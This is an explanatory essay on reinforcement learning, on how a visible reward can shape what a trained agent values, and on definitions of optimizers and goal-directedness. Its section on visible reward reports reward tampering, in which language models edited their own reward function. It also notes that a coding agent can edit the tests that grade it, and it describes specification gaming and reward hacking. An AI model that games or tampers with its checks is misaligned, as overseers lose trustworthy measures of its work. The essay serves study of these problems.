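# Whether learned AI agents are optimizers, and how a visible reward signal affects what they value

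## How reward reaches a trained agent, and the ways it can be visible

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions, and a scoring process turns the results into a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that well-rewarded behavior becomes more likely. Researchers have built game players and robot controllers this way, and since the release of ChatGPT in 2022 the method has been a standard stage in training language models. This training selects an agent for scoring well, but leaves open whether the finished agent chooses its actions to achieve a goal. If it does, its goal might be the reward, the task that the reward was supposed to measure, or something else that happened to occur alongside both. AI safety researchers disagree about this, and part of the disagreement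 depends on whether the agent can observe its own reward.

### The training loop

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the reinforcement learning loop with a thermostat that learns to keep a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat observes the room's temperature and turns the heater on or off, and the room warms or cools in response. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that maps temperatures to actions. In modern systems it is a neural network, whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers called weights. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. The training algorithm then changes the weights so that actions followed by reward become more probable. After many rounds, the thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it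 is warm.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, separates the agent's moment-to-moment choice of action from the slower revision of the policy's weights by a learning algorithm. In the thermostat, the policy takes in a temperature and outputs a heater setting, and only the learning algorithm receives the reward. Mikulik (2019), in *Utility ≠ Reward*, argues that a policy cannot be pursuing a reward it has no access to, since in the standard setup reward only adjusts the policy between actions.

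At deployment, developers usually stop the updates and freeze the weights. They can then turn off the scoring process, and the trained thermostat will still heat cold rooms. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, criticize the view behind this practice, that learning ends once an agent finds a solution. They would rather treat learning as continual adaptation.

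In reinforcement learning, the word "agent" can mean either a learner with its training algorithm attached or a frozen policy, which tends to obscure the difference between them. Abel and colleagues quote the standard textbook, in which Sutton and Barto write that a reinforcement learning agent "is always trying to increase the amount of reward it ..." That is a fair description of the learner, but not necessarily of the frozen policy.

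### The policy-gradient update

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's weights directly. Write θ for the weights, π(a | s) for the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, and R for the return, meaning the total reward over one episode. Let J(θ) be the return that the policy earns on average. The update follows the gradient of J, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest:

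∇J(θ) = E[ R · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

E is the average over episodes that the current policy generates. Each term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in weight space that makes the action taken at step t more likely. The return multiplies this term, so a larger positive return pushes the policy more strongly toward the actions taken, and a negative return pushes it away from them.

Lambert's full derivation shows why reward ends up in that position. The probability of an episode is the probability of its starting situation, multiplied by the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each next situation. J is the sum of every episode's return weighted by that probability. Changing the weights changes the probabilities, and the identity ∇p = p · ∇ log p turns the gradient of the sum back into an average that can be estimated by running the policy. Taking the logarithm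 splits the product into separate terms. The terms for the starting situation and the environment do not depend on θ, so they drop out of the gradient, leaving only the policy's terms. The return remains as a multiplier. The algorithm never differentiates it and needs no information about how the scorer arrived at it. So reward scales the update and is not an input to the policy. Some researchers take this to show that reward only reinforces behavior.

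A two-action agent with no observations is small enough to work by hand. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh give the update for this case. The policy stores one number H for each action, its preference, and converts the preferences into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. After each action the algorithm applies

H(a) ← H(a) + α · (R − b) · (1 if a was the action taken, otherwise 0, minus π(a))

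where α is the step size and b is a baseline, typically the average reward so far. Suppose both preferences start at 0, so that actions A and B each have a 50% chance, and let α be 0.4. The agent happens to take A. The table shows the policy after one update, for different rewards and baselines.

| Reward for taking A | Baseline | New H(A) | New H(B) | New chance of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 59.9% |
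| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 69.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 45.0% |

In the first row, the arithmetic for A is 0.4 × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, and for B it is 0.4 × (1 − 0) × (0 − 0.5) = −0.2. In the last row, the baseline makes a reward of 0 worse than average, so the chance of A falls. As Lambert explains, subtracting a baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected value, which is why nearly every practical method uses one.

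After the update, only a pair of preferences remains, not the reward. Machado notes in lecture slides on the same algorithm that these preferences have no further meaning in terms of reward, since adding 100 to both leaves the policy's behavior unchanged. The reward can't be recovered from the preferences either, because a reward of 4 with a step size of 0.1 would have left the same two numbers as a reward of 1 with a step size of 0.4.

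The same update trains language models. In *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or fragment of a word), and the policy is the model's probability distribution over tokens. Often a grader scores only the finished response, so *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) treats the whole response as one action. The update is then the response's score times the gradient of its log-probability. If a model writes 400 tokens to work through a math problem and scores 1, this simple form of the update pushes up the probability of all 400, including any that contributed nothing. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Lambert describes this penalty as a guard against over-optimization, since a reward built from human preferences is at best a proxy for what people want.

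### Value functions, and learning with or without a model

Many agents also learn to predict reward. A value function V(s) estimates the return the agent will collect from situation s onward, usually with later rewards discounted. In Murphy's example, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. To improve the estimate, after each step the algorithm adds the reward just received to the discounted prediction for the new situation, then moves its prediction for the previous situation toward that sum. Similarly, a Q function Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in situation s.

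Agents use these predictions in different ways, which affects how directly reward enters their decisions. In Q-learning, the agent looks up the predicted return of every available action and takes the action with the highest. Each choice therefore depends on an estimate of future reward, but the agent learned that estimate earlier. If the weights are frozen and the scoring rule then changes, the agent will keep choosing by the old predictions. Actor-critic methods use an actor to choose actions and a critic to predict returns. The critic supplies the baseline during training, and a frozen actor can run without it. PPO, which early chatbot training popularized, is an actor-critic method.

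All of these methods are model-free, because the agent learns a policy or a value function from experience without learning how its environment works. A model-based agent first learns to predict what follows each action, including the reward, and then uses those predictions to choose actions, for example by searching ahead through possible sequences of actions. A model-based thermostat would predict that ten minutes of heating will bring the room to 71°F, predict a reward of 1 for that temperature, and switch the heater on for that reason. Such an agent uses a learned copy of the reward function in every decision. Murphy's practical argument for model-based methods is that model-free methods may need a great many interactions to find a good policy.

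Developers mostly train language models with model-free, policy-based methods. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), model-free methods are the practical choice because the dynamics of language are intractable to model, and policy-based methods suit a vocabulary of 32,000 to 128,000 possible actions per step. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes methods that use a mathematical relation between policies and Q-values. When training includes the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the trained model's raw token scores minus the starting model's are proportional to Q-values. Someone with both models could therefore, in the ideal case, recover relative predictions of reward, even from a network trained purely as a policy. Whether the trained network itself computes those predictions remains open. Similarly, "model-free" describes the training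 method, and a network trained that way may or may not have learned to plan.

### Graders for language models

The thermostat's reward came from a one-line rule. Scoring a language model's output is more complicated, and researchers call the automated process that does it a grader. The older kind of grader is a reward model, a second neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and assigns scores that predict those choices. In the standard Bradley-Terry form, the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first response, so a one-point lead means about 73%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce responses that score higher. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement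 learning.

The newer kind is a program that checks the answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) lists pass-or-fail unit tests for code, exact matching of mathematical answers, overlap thresholds for marking out regions of an image, and validators of output format. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends such checks wherever a task allows them, because they take little compute and return the same score every time, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws a policy can exploit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) points out that correct answers to hard tasks may be rare, which leaves little to learn from, and that a checker usually captures a narrow notion of quality. A program that passes its tests earns the reward even if it is not a good program.

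Some developers use another language model as the grader and give it written instructions. Lambert reproduces one such prompt, in which the judge is told to compare the responses objectively and not to let their length or order influence its verdict. Any model that came across the prompt could read the grader's criteria, because they are written in ordinary prose.

Current recipes mix these sources. DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model, trained mainly on checkable problems and finished with a blend of checks and reward models. Developers of several 2026 models also train separate specialists by reinforcement learning, then train a single final model to match them. Lambert reports nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. In that last step, the graders' verdicts influence the final model indirectly, through the specialists trained on them.

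### Five ways a reward can be visible

In the standard loop, the policy does not observe the reward. But several common setups let it observe the reward or give it information about how the reward is produced. These setups differ in what the agent can learn from them and in what an experimenter can change to test whether the agent responds.

The simplest way to make reward visible is to feed past rewards back to the agent as numbers. Some tasks require this. Murphy discusses an agent that chooses between two slot machines with unknown payout rates and has to keep a running estimate of each. If the agent starts with no idea of the rate, one win moves its estimate from 1/2 to 2/3 and one loss moves it to 1/3, so its choices can change while its weights stay the same. Hubinger (2019), in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, proposed giving a trained agent the previous step's reward as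 part of its observation, then falsifying that number at test time to measure how far the agent keeps to the original objective. With a language model, the reward can be written into the text the model reads. In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), researchers showed a model its reward after each attempt at a task and, if the score fell below a threshold, told it to reflect on how to improve. The model could still see its earlier attempts and reflections on the next try.

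A second arrangement shows the agent the reward for each available action before it chooses. Delivery apps do this when they display the fee for every job a driver could accept, so the driver only has to compare them. A posted reward, like a Q function, assigns a number to each option, but unlike a frozen Q function, it comes from outside the agent and can change from one moment to the next. An experimenter can swap only the numbers and see whether the agent follows them or keeps choosing the options that used to have the high ones.

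In a third arrangement, the agent can read the grading rules. For a language model, these may be a rubric in the prompt, or they may be code. A model working on software usually operates in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment with its own files, and those files can include the tests that will decide its score. Even if the reward itself appears nowhere, the model can work out from the rules what any given answer would earn, including answers that satisfy the rules but miss their purpose.

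An agent that has already learned about graders can form expectations about its own grader without being shown anything about it. Language models train on text that includes descriptions of how developers train and score language models, and a model may combine this with cues in the task to form an expectation about what will score well. That expectation is stored in the weights, where it is harder to inspect than a displayed score, and it can be wrong. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) treats the question as a counterfactual one about how the model would have behaved if it had believed something else about its grader. One way to find out is to change the belief by further training and compare the behavior before and after. The post also suggests tracking how strongly a model favors the grader's preferences over the developer's intent, as a sign of where in training the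 model believes it is rewarded for unintended behavior.

Last, the agent may be able to write to the channel that carries its reward. An employee who fills in the timesheet used to calculate their wages has this kind of access. Researchers call it reward tampering when an agent uses such access to raise its reward. Specification gaming means scoring well through an unintended solution, and some researchers count tampering as an extreme case of it. The two are easier to tell apart if specification gaming covers only solutions that leave the scoring process alone. Language models have done both. In earlier experiments described in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, models trained on a series of exploitable tasks went on to edit their own reward function. The paper reports that gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, sometimes did so without such training, after rounds of reflection on its own low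 scores. The edits were rare and the model is old, so the result is weak evidence of how often current systems would do the same, but it shows that a model can arrive at reward tampering from information in its context alone.

One agent can have several of these at once. A coding model that runs the project's tests after each change sees the results. It can also read the test files to learn what they check and, unless its permissions prevent it, edit them.

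## Being optimized for an objective and pursuing an objective

A coding model rewarded for passing tests might be trying to pass tests, trying to write working software, or only following habits that tend to pass tests. Mikulik's essay *Utility ≠ Reward* is about the difference between what a process selects a system for and what the system itself pursues, if it pursues anything.

### Bottle caps, humans and trained policies

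A system can be the product of optimization without having an objective of its own, as with the bottle cap, which engineers have heavily optimized to keep liquid in a bottle. Even when a selected system does have objectives, they can differ from the one that drove its selection. Evolution selected our ancestors for replication, but people mostly want things that tend to accompany replication, such as a family or a legacy. Mikulik remarks that donating sperm and eggs would be far more popular if people wanted replication itself.

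A trained policy is also the product of a selection process, and it could resemble the bottle cap, the human or neither. Mikulik concludes that nobody can infer a policy's goal from its reward. The two examples show that this inference is invalid in general, but not how often it fails for neural networks. The human example also applies less well to an agent that can see its reward. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness and could not see any measure of it, so evolution could hardly have made them want it.

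The distinction can also be put formally. Training searches over weights θ for a low value of a loss L:

θ* ≈ argmin_θ L(θ)

In reinforcement learning, L is minus the average return. A run-time optimizer searches over actions instead. In each situation s, it picks the action whose expected outcome scores highest on some utility function U:

a*(s) = argmax_a E[ U(outcome) | s, a ]

The first line describes how the developers arrived at the weights, and the second describes what the network does when it runs. The first doesn't imply that any U exists. A thermostat that has learned "on below 70°F, otherwise off" may have the lowest possible loss without ever comparing outcomes. Even if a U exists, it need not equal −L. L scores a set of weights over all the training situations, while U scores individual outcomes, so "U = −L" can only mean that the agent ranks outcomes by the reward that training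 would have given them. Any other U that favors the same actions in the training situations produces exactly the same loss. Almost any behavior also maximizes some contrived U, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the system happens to do, so a useful definition of an optimizer must require more than maximizing some U.

### The maze with red doors

Mikulik illustrates the argument with an agent that learns to solve mazes. It earns reward for reaching the exit door, and in training every exit door is red. The developers then freeze the policy and test it in new mazes, where the doors are blue and red objects are scattered elsewhere.

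An agent trained to solve mazes might walk into walls or twitch in place when it is put in new mazes. This would show that its skills did not carry over, but we would learn nothing about any goal it might have. It might instead solve the new mazes as well as the old ones, or it might skillfully find a red object in every maze and ignore the exit. Agents that behave in these last two ways could have had the same training, with the same reward function and scores. If it makes sense to ascribe goals to them at all, their goals differ, and the difference must lie in their policies.

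Solving the new mazes is still weak evidence that an agent wants reward, because it is equally consistent with a goal of reaching doors. To tell these goals apart, an experimenter would need to separate doors from reward, for example with a door that no longer gives reward and a lever that does.

| Goal | Training: red doors | Test: blue doors, red objects elsewhere | Further test: a door that pays nothing, a lever that pays |
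|---|---|---|---|
| Reach doors | Door | Door | Door |
| Reach red things | Door | Red object | Whichever is red, if either |
| Obtain reward | Door | Door | Lever, if the agent knows that it pays |

### Whether an agent can pursue what it cannot observe

The last row of the table conflicts with the argument about access in *Utility ≠ Reward*, which Mikulik bases on the premise that "one cannot be pursuing something one has no direct access to."

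This is too strong as a general principle. A parent who buys life insurance wants their children to have money after the parent's death, which the parent will never observe. To pursue something, an agent needs some representation of it and some beliefs about which actions bring it about. Mikulik allows that a policy may contain a more or less accurate representation of the reward, and he says only that reward "standardly" stays with the training algorithm. The weaker premise that an agent can't pursue what it can neither observe nor represent does hold up. It rules out reward as a goal for the thermostat, and probably for a maze agent that sees only walls and doors, but not for an agent whose observations include its reward or a language model that can infer what its grader scores highly. Making reward visible therefore removes one obstacle to an agent having it as a goal.

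Other obstacles may remain, as an example in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows. An agent in a simulated 3D world has to visit colored spheres in an order that changes with every episode. It gains reward for each correct visit and loses reward for each wrong one, and its observations include its past reward. In training, a partner bot that knows the order is often present, and the agent learns to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot disappears. For the test, the researchers replaced this bot with one that visits the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it despite repeated penalties and scored far below a random policy.

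The agent's observations contained all the information it needed. But the partner was always right during training, so the agent had probably never gained anything by treating a penalty as a reason to stop following. The training also included a separate objective of predicting where the partner was, which may have led the network to focus on the partner. This single agent from 2022 shows that an agent can see its reward, be competent at its task, and still pursue something else, but it can't show that visible reward usually goes unused.

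### Why the training data leave the goal open

Two settings of a network's weights can both score well on the training data but behave differently on new data. The training scores give no reason to prefer one over the other. According to Shah and colleagues, which one training produces depends on chance, including the random initial weights, and on inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution that the network and its training algorithm tend to find.

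The two policies don't need to score exactly the same in training. Shah and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent gains a point for each apple, loses a point when a monster catches it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around, and then ran it for 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. It could have learned from its training data that apples earn points and shields don't, but collecting shields had worked well enough during training. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included some monster-free stretches, switched to apples at the right time.

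A language model can make a similar error without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples in which the model asks a user for the values of unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Every example had exactly two unknowns. When the researchers then asked for 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering. The examples fit both a rule of asking only when necessary and a rule of always asking at least once.

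More varied training data can break many of these ties, but perhaps not all of them. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider a weather-reporting AI whose developers can check its answers about temperature and rainfall but have no measurements of sunshine. The developers want it to report what it believes about sunshine too. Answering honestly fits all the training feedback, but so does giving whatever answer the evaluators would mark as true. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behavior is certain to produce the honest agent, even if all the training feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't show how likely training is to fail. But developers can't rule out the goal "do what the evaluation scores highly" by adding more examples of the same kind, because the evaluation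 produces the scores for those examples too. The possible learned objectives therefore always include one about the grader, provided that the agent can represent the grader.

In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which developers or users give the system an imperfect proxy for what they want. The two can occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that reward tampering can be a form of goal misgeneralization. On that view, an agent may learn to seek the reward itself while earning reward and doing the task coincide, and this becomes apparent only when the agent gets a chance to change the scoring.

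### CoinRun

When Mikulik wrote in 2019, the maze agent was hypothetical. Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran the first experiments of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their best-known one uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. The researchers trained agents with PPO on 100,000 automatically generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end. Then they moved the coin to random places. The agents still crossed the levels competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

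An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident, so the raw success rate is misleading. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication with the same amount of training, reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the randomized levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When the trained agent missed the coin, it kept moving to the right, past the coin.

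The agent might have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level rather than to move right, since the coin always lay next to that wall in training. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. The critic, however, assigned the highest value to positions just in front of the wall, and in a comparison of 950 game images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its predictions. So the actor and the critic had learned different proxies for the coin, and a network's own prediction of reward may be a poor guide to the actual reward or to what the policy will do.

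When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents ran past it much less often in the test, and more randomization helped further. Improvement came more slowly in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the mouse learned to go to that corner. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within larger and larger regions around the corner, the mouse continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

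Another of their agents came to treat a means as something like an end. It earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. The test reversed that ratio, and the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

These results show that the goal that best describes an agent's behavior can differ from the reward. They do not show that the network contains a U and searches for actions that maximize it. An agent may be able to run right and jump over obstacles without doing either, and Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their work does not demonstrate learned optimizers. Their formal definition uses only behavior. It compares how probable a path would be for an agent pursuing some reward function with how probable it would be for a "device" that follows a fixed rule. In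 a grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being an agent by this measure, and one that got lost from a new starting point had about 7%. The calculation becomes intractable in large environments, so the conclusion about CoinRun is based on observing what the agents did.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The CoinRun result leaves open whether an agent's behavior in unfamiliar situations reflects stable preferences or only looks purposeful in a few tests the experimenters picked. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find either one target or two in sequence in small mazes, where each target was an object of a particular shape and color. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. They tried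 to summarize each agent's choices by giving every object a single score, so that the difference between two scores determined how likely the agent was to prefer one object to the other. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training had not required the agents to be this consistent about objects they had never had to choose between.

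So these agents behave roughly as if they had a U, at least over objects in a maze. That U depends on the agent's whole training history. Features of the first target kept some of their value after training on the second, even when the second target did not share them. When the two targets shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the second target's other feature gained less than it otherwise would have. Training on the same two targets in the opposite order could therefore produce an agent with noticeably different preferences.

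There is no simple rule yet for predicting which feature will influence an agent more. Shape influenced these agents more than color did. In an earlier maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched the original target in color but not shape, 89% of the time.

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, ran an experiment similar to CoinRun on language models. They turned grade-school math problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on 1,266 of them, with the correct answer always at option A. Every reward was correct. On 135 new questions with shuffled answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, close to guessing. The same model trained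 on shuffled answers got about 67%. Larger Qwen2.5 models stayed accurate under the same biased training, but size alone did not prevent the failure, since Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%.

Some of the models could still do the math. An automated judge found that Qwen2.5-3B had reasoned to the correct answer and then selected a wrong option in 66% of cases, compared with 6% after unbiased training. A stricter check, which only compared the final number in the reasoning with the right answer, put the figures at 19% and 0%. By either measure, the model could still solve problems but no longer reliably chose the answer it had worked out, much as the CoinRun agent could still cross a level but no longer reached the coin.

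The habit also spread beyond math. Mishra and colleagues prompted the models to choose between a harmful option and an honest job. After biased training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when it was option A, and never when it was option B. If the options had not been swapped, an experimenter might have concluded that the model had learned to prefer harm. This result comes from one prompt and one small model. But a preference for the letter A requires no search and hardly any representation of outcomes, so it also shows how minimal the "goal" in "goal misgeneralization" can be.

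Reward is also an unreliable guide to other things inside a network. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained small recurrent networks to steer a hidden machine into a target state, then tested whether the machine's current state could be decoded from each network's internal activity. The networks failed this test for 86 of 103 machines in which no input ever merges two states. Most of the networks that failed also earned little reward, and high reward without a decodable state was rare. In these tasks, high reward was therefore fairly good evidence, but not proof, that a network had learned the state.

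Changing the training objective may make misgeneralization less likely. Standard training raises the average return. If the coin is out of place in one level out of 1,000, an agent that always runs right loses at most a thousandth of its average return, so training does little to correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies an alternative that minimizes the agent's worst expected regret, where regret is the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own. Always running right has the largest possible regret in the one unusual level, so that level now matters most. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes average return, but not when it minimizes the worst expected regret. In its grid-world tests, regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, although they did not always find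 the minimax policy. The approach still requires the unusual level to be available during training.

### The objection that only behavior matters

Mikulik argues that a policy's goal matters because developers never get to optimize performance over every situation a system will meet. At best, they know that it does well in situations like those in training. In an unfamiliar situation, a system whose skills carry over will use them for whatever goal it actually has. This is his answer to an objection he raises himself, that a system's motivation makes no practical difference if it performs optimally, since users experience only what it does. Even a proof that the reward was safe to maximize would offer little reassurance, since the agent might have learned a different goal that earned the same reward in training.

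This is a good answer to anyone who would judge a system by its training scores. It is less convincing to someone who cares about behavior in both familiar and unfamiliar situations. That person uses goals to predict what the system will do, and looking inside the network is only one way to find them. Shah and colleagues define goals by behavior and do not require the model to represent them internally. Brown and Young go further and predict their agents' preferences from the training history alone, using a simple model with a few variables.

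The difficulty with behavioral methods is choosing what to test. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned, before 2020, to book restaurant tables whenever a user wanted to see friends. During the pandemic it might keep booking restaurants and argue with a user who asked for a video call. Developers who tested it in 2019 would have had no particular reason to include a pandemic. Similarly, Brown and Young's predictions cover only the features they chose to vary. Mikulik prefers the internal approach, partly because he finds that understanding how a system makes its decisions explains more than generalizing from its behavior. But in 2019 he considered most learned systems hopelessly opaque and knew of little work that had looked for objectives inside them.

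## What makes a system an optimizer, and what it means to encode a value

Mikulik prefers to look inside a network, which fits a definition he helped to write. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Other researchers' definitions depend on what a system brings about, how well a goal predicts its behavior, or whether it would act differently if its actions had different consequences. A thermostat is an optimizer under some of these definitions but not others, and a language model is harder to classify.

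### Search over an explicit objective

Gradient descent meets this definition because it searches through possible weights, and a planning program meets it because it compares routes. A trained network could meet it too. Hubinger and colleagues point to TreeQN, a Q-learning agent that estimates the value of an action by looking ahead through a tree of predicted situations. Its programmers built the search in, but an ordinary network with enough capacity might learn something similar. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that is itself an optimizer a mesa-optimizer, after a Greek word for "below", because another optimizer, the training algorithm, produced it. The term refers to the whole network, not a smaller agent inside it.

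By this definition, you can't tell from a system's behavior whether it is an optimizer. A chess program that looks ahead would play identically to an enormous table that lists the program's move for each position, but only the program would be an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the objective that a network uses in its search from its behavioral objective, which is the one an ideal observer would infer from its actions.

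Search matters to them because a network that computes each action from an objective should keep pursuing that objective in new situations, where its training gives it no ready-made response. But they treat this as a working assumption, and concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective.

It is also unclear how much search a system must do to count as an optimizer. An image classifier computes a score for each label and outputs the highest, yet Hubinger and colleagues say that such networks are generally not optimizers. So picking the highest score can't be enough by itself. We could also require that the scores estimate how good each option's consequences would be. A Q-learning agent would then be a borderline case, because its scores do estimate this, but it gets them from a learned function without predicting what would happen.

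### Reaching a target despite disturbance

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, starts from a short program that finds the square root of 2. The program stores a guess x and repeatedly moves it downhill on (x² − 2)²:

x ← x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2)

From a guess of 1, the first step gives 1.004. If someone pauses the program and changes the guess to 3, the next step gives 2.916, and later steps move it back toward 1.414. Most programs would crash or return a wrong answer after such a change.

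Flint generalizes from this to physical systems, defining an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from a much larger set of starting ones, and continues to do so when disturbed along the way. The larger set, called the basin of attraction, always has a boundary. Overwriting the guess with −3, for instance, would put it outside the basin, and the program would converge to −1.414.

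A tree is an optimizing system, because it grows toward full size from many starting points and recovers from the loss of a branch. A ball in a valley is a weak optimizing system. With a robot that lifts the ball over any barrier, the system can recover from many more kinds of disturbance, so optimization comes in degrees. A bottle cap is not an optimizing system, because spilled water does not return to the bottle.

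Flint's definition applies to whole systems, such as the robot together with the ball and the valley. He thinks it is often a mistake to ask which part does the optimizing. A person can't earn money without a liver, but it would be odd to call the liver an optimizer for money. For a trained agent, the definition therefore applies to the policy and its environment together, not to either one alone.

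Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, divides the term "optimizer" into two kinds of process, selection and control. A selection process tries out many options, gets feedback on each, and is judged only on its final output. Training a network and natural selection are both examples. A control process gets only one run, in which every action counts. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which has to steer by its sensors and can't undo a turn. A chess program does both, because every move counts in the actual game, but the program chooses each move by trying out many in its own model of the board.

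Demski looks for a sharp boundary and doesn't find one. He considers defining control by whether earlier choices affect later options, but a gambler choosing among slot machines is a counterexample. The gambler's choices don't change the machines, but Demski still counts this as control because every pull wins or loses real money. He ends up with two clusters of cases and says he is still somewhat confused about how they relate.

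### Inferring a goal from behavior

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may treat something as having beliefs and goals when doing so helps us to predict it. He called this the intentional stance. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn it into a calculation, which Langosco and colleagues later used for their grid worlds. An observer weighs a device's fixed rule against an agent's goal, pursued with occasional mistakes. If both kinds of explanation start out equally likely, then

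P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the observed actions averaged over possible goals, and M_d is their probability averaged over possible rules. In the general version, shorter descriptions get more weight.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid containing four balloons. When it went straight to one balloon, the goal explanation was about 940 times as likely as the rule explanation. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the rule explanation was far more likely. When it followed the walls, the rule "turn right at a wall" described its movement better than a goal of avoiding walls. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, so efficiency was not essential.

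MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between two labels with a score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single choice among n actions,

MEG = max over β of E[ log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ], where π_β(a | s) ∝ exp(β · E[U | a, s])

Here U is a candidate goal, and π_β is the most random policy that achieves a given level of success at it. When β is 0, π_β chooses at random, and as β grows, it chooses the best action more reliably. The score is how much better the best such policy predicts the system's actions than random guessing does. With several decisions, the score sums the terms for each one.

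A mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time scores 0.19, because the best prediction of its moves has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. Because β can be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69.

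The score depends heavily on which outcomes the experimenter includes in U. Suppose a display shows which of two levers will give a reward, each lever is the rewarded one half the time, and an agent always pulls the one shown. If U depends only on which lever the agent pulls, the agent scores 0, because it pulls each lever equally often and seems to have no preference. If U depends on both the lever and the display, the agent scores 0.69. An experimenter who leaves the display out of U will therefore miss a pointer goal completely. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about agents that follow instructions.

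### Changing what actions lead to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes defining agents as systems that "would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different ..." A rock that happens to fit a pipe does not meet this definition. It blocks the flow of water as well as if someone had chosen it for the purpose, but it would be no different if the pipe were wider.

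They illustrate it with another mouse, which stands on ice between two squares. It moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right gets the cheese in 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of trials, and going left gets it in 30%. Going left becomes better if the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way. If the mouse switches direction after it has had a chance to learn about the change, it is adapting to the consequences of its actions.

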